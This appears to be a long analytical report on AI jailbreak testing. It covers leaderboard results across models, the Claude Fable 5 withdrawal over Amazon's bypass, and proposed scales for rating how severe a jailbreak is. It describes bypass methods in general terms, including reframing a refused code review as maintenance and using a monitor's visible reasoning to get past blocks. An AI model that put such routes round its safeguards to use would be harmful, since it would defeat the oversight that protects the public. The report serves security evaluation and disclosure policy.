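| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The middle column is the most worrying one for xAI and Google, which make Grok and Gemini. Of the combinations the tester chose, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46% for Gemini, although the tester hadn't tailored them to either model. Someone with the tester's experience would hardly have to search for a universal jailbreak.

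The tester mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already exposed. Across the two models and five domains, the tester's combinations tended to succeed more often where the random ones did (a rank correlation of 0.93). Either company could therefore have found where its safeguards were weakest by running inexpensive random tests.

Many of the 448 jailbreaks for Grok are combinations that share techniques, so they are not 448 separate flaws. Timm and colleagues adjust their cost estimates for this overlap, but they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so the estimates are more useful for comparing models than as prices. The lowest estimate for any domain on Grok was $24.

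Without a jailbreak, almost all the chemical and explosives requests failed on every model, and the models rated nearly all of them as harmful when asked. Grok and Gemini could evidently recognise the harm in the plain requests, so the jailbreaks either disguised it or stopped the models from acting on what they recognised.

Newer models were not always harder to jailbreak. Ten of the tester's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains, and random search found more universal jailbreaks on it overall than on Grok 4.3. The tests also found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models.

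Timm and colleagues attribute Anthropic's and OpenAI's results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. That is plausible, but they tested each system as a whole, so they can't show which layer stopped the attacks. OpenAI's own tests suggest that better refusal training was not the main reason for its results. Without the outer safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. On a difficult set of requests about severe biological misuse, 94.3% of its replies were safe, compared with 95.8% of GPT-5.5's.

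Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, objected that the leaderboard was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. The count does treat all jailbreaks alike, but each of the 249 obtained answers to most of the requests in a domain chosen for its danger, so differences in severity don't account for the gap between Gemini and the models with no jailbreaks.

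### What a result of zero rules out

Suppose that a share *p* of all the possible combinations would work as universal jailbreaks on a model. The chance that *n* random draws include none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a result of zero, set that chance to 5% and solve:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If more than about 0.3% of the combinations worked on Fable 5, a random sample of 1,000 would have missed them all less than one time in 20.

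A rate of 0.3% is low, but with 100 million combinations, the result is compatible with as many as 300,000 that work. Even if there were that many, an attacker drawing at random would need over 300 draws on average to find one.

The formula doesn't apply to the 500 combinations the tester chose, because they aren't a random sample. Their failure shows that one skilled person's best guesses didn't work, which is useful to know but hard to express as a percentage.

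The 0.3% limit also does not cover attacks outside FAR.AI's pool. Timm and colleagues left out all methods that adapt an attack to the target's responses, because such methods are often more complex and expensive. UK AISI's automated attack on production classifiers is one such method, and another million random draws from the pool would not measure how well Fable 5 resists it.

A model with a zero in the table may still have given harmful answers. A combination that obtained 50 of the 72 answers in a domain would fall short of the bar and not be counted, even though it would be enough for someone who needs only one answer.

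The grading affects the counts too. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each reply for whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. People on FAR.AI's team checked 600 replies and found that the grader had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, including a third of those in biology.

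These misses can make a working jailbreak score below the threshold. If the grader misses 23.6% of successes at random, a combination that works on 90% of requests will score only about 69%. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

The same error could in principle have hidden jailbreaks on the two models where none were found. The human check is somewhat reassuring, because it found no real successes in 100 replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. But both are older models, and by the formula above, finding none in 100 replies is compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%.

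### How long experts take

UK AISI uses a different measure, the time its testers need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies compared two unnamed models released six months apart. His team needed about ten minutes to jailbreak the earlier one and over seven hours for the later one.

That is real progress, though part of the difference may be because the team broke the earlier model with a public attack they already knew, so none of the ten minutes went to inventing one. Two models are also too few to establish a trend across the industry. At the time of the talk, in December 2025, the team had broken every model it had tried, and the newest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

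Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate investment, such as classifiers and extra training, rather than to models becoming smarter. His evidence is a public contest that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety. Models that scored higher on GPQA's science questions tended to be slightly harder to break, but the effect was tiny compared with the roughly fortyfold increase in the time his team needed to break a model.

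FAR.AI's results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, show what can happen without that investment. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill bypassed its built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. One public jailbreak, written for the model's predecessor, still worked unchanged, so DeepSeek had apparently not taken even the basic step of blocking a published attack.

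Davies calls time a rough measure, and it depends heavily on who is attacking. His team had been doing this for two years. A beginner might need weeks to find what they found in seven hours, or might never find it, but could use it within minutes if someone published it. The testers also improve as the safeguards do, so the same seven hours might mean a stronger defence in 2026 than in 2025.

### Two results for GPT-5.6

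UK AISI's testers could see inside the monitor and had the exact wording of OpenAI's safety policies. Some of their jailbreaks let the model complete long tasks as an agent, including finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. The jailbroken model seemed to lose no capability on public tests of offensive cybersecurity skill.

FAR.AI's attackers, by contrast, had a fixed list of combinations and no inside information. If a combination failed, they moved on to the next without working out why. An expert who can read the monitor's reasoning after each attempt can learn what triggered the block, change that part and try again.

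The tests also took place at different times. OpenAI had worked to block UK AISI's jailbreaks by the time it published the system card on 9 July. Four private testing firms had been attacking the system since early June, and OpenAI says it fixed everything they found before launch. FAR.AI's results describe the models as of the following week, so its researchers probably attacked a system that outside testers had just spent over a month helping to repair.

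The timing doesn't fully explain the difference, since OpenAI also made repairs between UK AISI's rounds and the testers still broke the system each time.

GPT-5.6 Sol therefore seems well protected against someone who collects techniques from the internet and tries them in bulk, but not against a skilled team with time and detailed feedback. Most would-be attackers are closer to the lone collector, but a state intelligence service is closer to the skilled team, though it would not have OpenAI's help.

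Timm and colleagues call their test a minimal standard. They argue that failing it shows a provider hasn't adopted defences that its competitors have already publicly described and deployed, but they don't claim that passing makes a system secure. The failures of Grok and Gemini are therefore stronger evidence than the successes of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

### Access given to testers

Giving testers inside information makes a system look less secure than it is against ordinary attackers. It also makes the test more useful, because testers can find in hours a flaw that might take criminals months, so the provider can fix it first.

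Companies are hard to compare by their published results, because a provider that shows testers everything will tend to collect more reports of jailbreaks than one that offers them only the public API. OpenAI's admission that UK AISI broke GPT-5.6 doesn't show that GPT-5.6 is weaker than a model whose maker hasn't invited anyone to test it. The leaderboard avoids this problem by running the same combinations against every model.

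### How many tries the attacker gets

Tests that allow only one message can understate how often an attack succeeds when the attacker can keep talking. Cisco, the networking company, compared single-message and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the attack success rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single messages to 73% over several turns. The rate for GPT-5.4 rose from a few per cent to nearly 25%, and the rates for the Claude models rose from a few per cent to between 11% and 16%.

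The ranking also changed. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively poorly on single messages but had the lowest attack success rate of any model over several turns, about 8%. A buyer who looked only at the usual single-message scores would have missed this.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88% of the time with its reasoning mode off, which is the default. Turning reasoning on roughly halved that rate. A published score for the model means little unless the testers say which setting they used.

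More tries also give the grader more chances to be wrong. Suppose a grader mistakes 2.3% of safe replies for harmful ones, as FAR.AI's did, and a test counts a model as broken if the grader marks any of 100 replies as harmful. If the mistakes are independent, even a perfectly safe model has about a 90% chance of counting as broken. OpenAI warns of a similar effect in its multi-turn evaluation, where a high attack budget requires both the model and the grader to get every case right. OpenAI treats those results as directional rather than as a firm measurement.

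### Whether the answers are any use

FAR.AI's graders counted a jailbreak as successful only if the reply gave specific, actionable guidance on the task the attacker had asked about. Replies that agreed to help but stayed vague did not count, though some of the looser grading in the poetry studies might have marked them unsafe.

But nobody checked whether the guidance was correct. The people who validated the grader were experts in attacking models, not in chemistry or biology, and they checked whether an answer had enough detail for a specialist to assess.

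The marking scheme that Timm and colleagues wrote limits what their results show about danger. They collected answers to each request from a version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that they had already jailbroken, and used these to list the harmful content that a successful reply should contain. Much of what the graders looked for was therefore information that an open-weight model could already supply. The leaderboard shows convincingly that Grok's safeguards fail, but it does not show that an attacker would learn more from Grok than from DeepSeek.

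Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable, as the disguises tested on Claude Opus 4 did, but providers can't rely on this. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak left GPT-5.6 Sol's score on cybersecurity tasks almost unchanged when blocking was off. Timm and colleagues cite other research from 2026 suggesting that the loss disappears as models become more capable. A stronger model may be able to follow a complicated disguise and still solve the problem.

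FAR.AI plans to measure the quality of answers in later editions. For now, its counts are best read as the number of ways past the safeguards, regardless of how good the resulting answers are.

### Who does the testing

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies assess reported jailbreaks privately and have an incentive to play down their severity. Researchers who report a jailbreak may also have to sign agreements that stop them from publishing it. If so, the public record will underreport failures, especially for the companies with the strictest agreements.

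Outside testers have interests too. Gleave, one of the leaderboard's authors, leads FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for AI companies. FAR.AI showed the companies the full results before publication so that they could correct factual errors and improve their security. This gives little reason to doubt the large gap between the two pairs of models, but it would matter more if the ranking depended on close judgements about a few replies.

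A published method gives readers more reason to trust a test than a promise of independence does. FAR.AI explains how it chose the requests and graded the answers, and it reports the grader's error rates. It leaves working jailbreaks out of the public version, but government bodies and established researchers can ask for the withheld material.

### Newer models on Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes models released after FAR.AI's tests. For chemical and biological weapons, it gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, and it has results for 54 models. By early December 2026, the newest with scores on both subjects were these:

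| Model | Chemical | Biological | Attempts for an even chance of one biological success, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 11 |

The first two columns of figures are Gray Swan's, and the last is calculated from the biological rate. The last column shows why a rate of a few per cent is less reassuring than it sounds, since an attacker with a 2.9% chance on each attempt would probably succeed at least once in 24 attempts.

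Real attempts aren't independent. A request that fails in one form may fail in similar forms for the same reason, which raises the number of attempts an attacker needs, but learning from each failure can lower it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure, so repeated attempts do help.

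These percentages aren't directly comparable with FAR.AI's zeros. On the tracker, each attempt that worked counts as a success, whereas FAR.AI counted only methods that worked on most of a domain. A model could easily score a few per cent on the tracker and zero on FAR.AI's measure.

Gemini 4 Neon's rates are about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's for chemical weapons and twice as high for biological ones. The gap is much smaller than the one FAR.AI found between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two tests are too different to show that Google has been catching up.

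Gray Swan also collects new attacks through public contests with cash prizes. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The company's contests cover prompt injection as well as jailbreaks, so these rates aren't comparable with the ones for chemical and biological weapons.

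Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once, and they averaged more than 130 successes each. An average success rate per attempt therefore overstates how often most people who might try to misuse a model would succeed, and greatly understates it for the few who are good at it.

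## How serious a jailbreak is: the Claude Fable 5 case and the rating scales

A success rate measures how often bypasses work but not how much harm each one could do. In June 2026, a dispute over the seriousness of a single bypass ended with the US government restricting Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic withdrawing it from all customers for almost three weeks.

### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker who also published the model's alleged system prompt, soon claimed to have bypassed its restrictions and posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the answers and that the others contained only general information from public sources.

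Anthropic also pointed out, correctly, that getting past the model's refusals doesn't disable the separate classifiers. But it said that a true jailbreak has to give meaningful help with something like bioweapons development or a sophisticated cyberattack. Under that definition, no jailbreak could be minor, and a company could truthfully deny any jailbreaks while people got past its safeguards every day. By the end of the month, Anthropic was using the word more broadly and sorting jailbreaks by severity.

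Researchers at Amazon found a different bypass. According to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, which summarises reports from several American outlets, Amazon raised its concerns with senior officials on 11 June. One source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion of the model. Officials then spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the bypass was narrow and didn't give general access to the model's abilities.

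On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the American use of export controls on AI.

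The two sides disagree about what warning Anthropic received. James (2026), in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, reported a claim by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that the government had warned Anthropic and the company had refused to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. Anthropic also complained that the directive gave no details of the government's concern. Both accounts could be partly true, since Anthropic knew about the bypass during the talks but didn't consider it serious enough to justify withdrawing the model.

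Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method, although Financial Express notes that nobody has explained the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said officials never raised it with the company. They accused Anthropic of ignoring a recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. The order provided for a clearinghouse that could have approved the release, but Anthropic released the model before the government had set it up. The process was supposed to be voluntary, so Anthropic could hardly have violated it, but the officials who had just designed it had some reason to feel bypassed.

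### What Amazon's researchers obtained

Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes her account. The researchers gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did closely related work when the researchers presented it as routine maintenance. They then used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris concluded that this "should never have triggered an export control".

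Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

More than 100 security experts and technology executives, including Moussouris, made a similar argument in an open letter to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director. They asked the government to lift the controls, saying that the controls were taking the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

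This is good evidence that what the researchers obtained was harmless, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself. A test on known and planted flaws shows little about what the same approach would produce on code with a flaw that no other model can find, and blocking that ability is one of the main purposes of Fable 5's classifiers. The demonstration code also came close to exploit development, which Anthropic says Fable 5 should refuse. In its 12 June statement, the company had mentioned only the discovery of minor, known flaws.

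So the government had a reason to investigate urgently, but its reason for removing the model from sale looks much weaker. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. That warning gained some support the following month, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in it.

Some critics of the decision still accepted the government's right to make one like it. Mowshowitz, who thought there had been no jailbreak, wrote that the White House needs the power to have a model taken offline and deserves some deference in an emergency. He also thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

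The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier Anthropic had trained to block Amazon's technique. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, credits CAISI with verifying Anthropic's figure that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the safeguards, not that it verified this figure.

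### The safety margin and the four kinds of cyber use

Fable 5 was already strict before the new classifier added to its false positives in ordinary programming. Anthropic had launched it with a much wider safety margin than any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the model's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, citing the question "What is protein?" as an example.

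Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor, meaning that each reached only requests inside the margin. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, are more serious, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious. If a provider widens its margin, more of the bypasses people find will be minor, so the number of reported jailbreaks could rise while the system becomes safer.

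Where the margin lies depends on what the provider wants to block in the first place. Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test it), developing exploits, finding flaws that other available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
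| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

Almost every technique in the table has some defensive use. Security teams regularly practise evading detection and copying data out of a network, for instance, but Anthropic prohibits help with both because they are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. Whether high-risk work is legitimate or criminal depends mostly on who is doing it and whether the system's owner agreed. A classifier can't determine either from the text of a request, so for now Anthropic blocks high-risk requests from security professionals as well as from criminals.

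Finding software flaws falls into two categories, depending on what other companies' models can find. If only Fable 5 can find a certain kind of flaw, Anthropic wants to block the search. Once several widely available models can find it, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find it too, because defenders gain more than attackers from learning what needs fixing. The rule makes sense as policy but is hard for a classifier to apply. When a user submits a large program for checking, the classifier has to allow or block the search before anyone knows what flaws the program contains or how hard they are to find. Amazon's bypass is an example of this problem. Anthropic treated it as low-risk because the flaws turned out to be easy to find.

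### Anthropic's severity scale

Governments and companies had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic blamed the lack of a shared standard for much of the uncertainty that follows the discovery of a new jailbreak. In July it published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

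A rater scores four things:

- *Capability gain*, written *g* below, is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Help that would speed up an expert scores highest. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
- *Breadth* (*b*) is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw gets 0.
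- *Ease of weaponisation* (*w*) is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
- *Discoverability* (*d*) is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A published one gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets 0.

The calculation then works like this:

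if *g* = 0, the level is CJS-0;

otherwise, the level is set by the total *g* + *b* + *w* + *d*.

Raters can raise the resulting rating but can't lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when no fix is likely soon, when attackers could combine the jailbreak with another open problem, or when the jailbreak has produced something severe in itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and a simple database attack of the sort found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

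The capability gain score depends on what else is available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose somebody had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it. No other tool could have found the flaw, and attackers could have used it against an enormous number of systems. The capability gain score would be high, and after adding the other three scores, the rater would classify the jailbreak as severe.

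Now suppose that somebody uses the same technique on a present-day model, which finds the same flaw and gives the same answer. Capability gain is measured against what attackers can do without the model, and every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the gain is 0. The calculation stops there and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, even if the technique is public, easy and broad.

This seems the right way to estimate extra harm, and it follows the same reasoning as Brown and colleagues' measure of the extra help an attacker gets. But the result depends heavily on which task the rater tries. Someone who tested a technique only on Log4Shell today would give it a 0, even if it could also make the model reveal undiscovered flaws. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would also get CJS-0, and the government could fairly ask whether anyone had tried it on a hard task. The scale gives the two sides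 common terms for that argument, but they would still need to agree on the test.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, which counts Anthropic among its founding members, released version 1.0 of a similar scale. Its aim, according to Kumari, in *Explained*, is a common way of measuring how severe a bypass of a model's cybersecurity safeguards is. The Forum asked for comments by 21 December and advised people not to rely on the scale in the meantime. It scores four components from 0 to 3, as described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*:

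| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing tools and models | The jailbroken model is about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can carry out an automated attack with little effort |
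| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Raters add all four to get an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits the result in both directions, so a jailbreak that offers nothing new can't get a high rating by being popular. For example, a jailbroken model might help someone flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Criminals already sell that service, so the gain is 0 unless the model makes the attack better than one the person could buy.

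The jailbreaks that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 show that the same jailbreak can score high on one component and low on another. The jailbroken model seemed to lose none of its skill at cyberattacks, which suggests a high score for capability gain. But the testers could read the monitor's reasoning, and the Forum gives a low score for discovery when an attacker needs special access. A published jailbreak with the same effect would score higher overall. This ranking is sensible for deciding which of two problems to fix first, but it could lead a provider to underrate a jailbreak that a well-funded intelligence service could find without help.

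Discovery scores can also change suddenly. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique that scores 0 because a researcher has kept it secret would get the maximum score as soon as someone posted it online. Its low score depends on the researcher's discretion as well as on the provider's safeguards.

Because the baseline moves, a company's rating of a jailbreak on its own model can depend on other companies' safeguards. Tom's Hardware explains that an attacker's existing alternatives include other language models with fewer safeguards. The weak protection that FAR.AI found on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore lower the rating of a jailbreak on another company's model. If one jailbreak worked on two equally capable models, a rater could even treat each model as the alternative to the other and rate the jailbreak 0 on both. Those ratings would measure the extra harm from each failure quite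 accurately but wouldn't show that both companies had failed. The Forum cautions that a 0 doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and that companies should handle it through their usual policies.

### Who does the rating

Both scales borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 for almost two decades. Resilient Cyber welcomes the idea but points out that CVSS worked better as a shared language than as a guide to what to fix. A CVSS score doesn't reflect whether criminals are using a flaw or can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced rules based on CVSS scores with a method that includes these factors.

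A jailbreak scale can have the same blind spot. Resilient Cyber compares a chatbot that answers customers' questions with an agent that can change a company's live computer systems. The same jailbreak could embarrass a company using the chatbot but shut down one using the agent. The model's provider often doesn't know how each customer uses it, so its rating can only be a starting point, and Resilient Cyber doubts that most organisations would finish the assessment themselves.

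The newsletter's author worries more that the companies being rated own the scale. The author would prefer an independent home such as OWASP, a non-profit for software security that is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, but admits to being biased as a founding member of that project. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* presents another scale, which scores jailbreak methods by severity, flexibility and real-world impact. If each company and regulator used a different scale, a "high" rating would mean little unless readers knew which scale it came from.

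Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a jailbreak one developer places in its most serious class may barely interest another, and that developers often don't publish their criteria. They support Anthropic's scale because it makes the criteria public, but developers still have an incentive to score their own failures leniently. That incentive is strongest at the bottom of the capability gain scale, where the difference between a small gain and none decides whether the other scores count at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

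### Reporting a jailbreak

Outsiders can question a jailbreak's rating only if they know the jailbreak exists. Anthropic's unusually open programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for submissions. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they choose the participants and require secrecy. Anthropic's secrecy requirement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it gives permission to disclose them.

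Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the cybersecurity programme because of pressure after the Fable 5 dispute. The timing supports this, but the two subjects also call for different rules. A software company can patch a flaw after someone publishes it, but nobody can patch a toxin. That is a good reason to keep the prompts and answers secret, but not to forbid a researcher to mention, a year after the repair, that a serious jailbreak existed.

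Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they run for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which give them no way to describe a method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a record of a warning could later help someone prove negligence.

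They want companies to accept reports year-round, on every dangerous subject, and to write narrower secrecy agreements. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the company has had time to fix the problem. They could also warn governments and other developers, which matters because one technique often works on several companies' models. Anthropic has separately promised to notify the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing.

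In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, rate them on a common scale and inform every affected company at once. It would also publish figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how long companies take to fix them. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled ordinary software flaws this way since 1988. If it had existed, Amazon's researchers could have sent their report to a neutral expert, who might have tried the bypass on harder code before anyone had to decide whether to recall a model. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT centre, but AI companies are free to ignore them.
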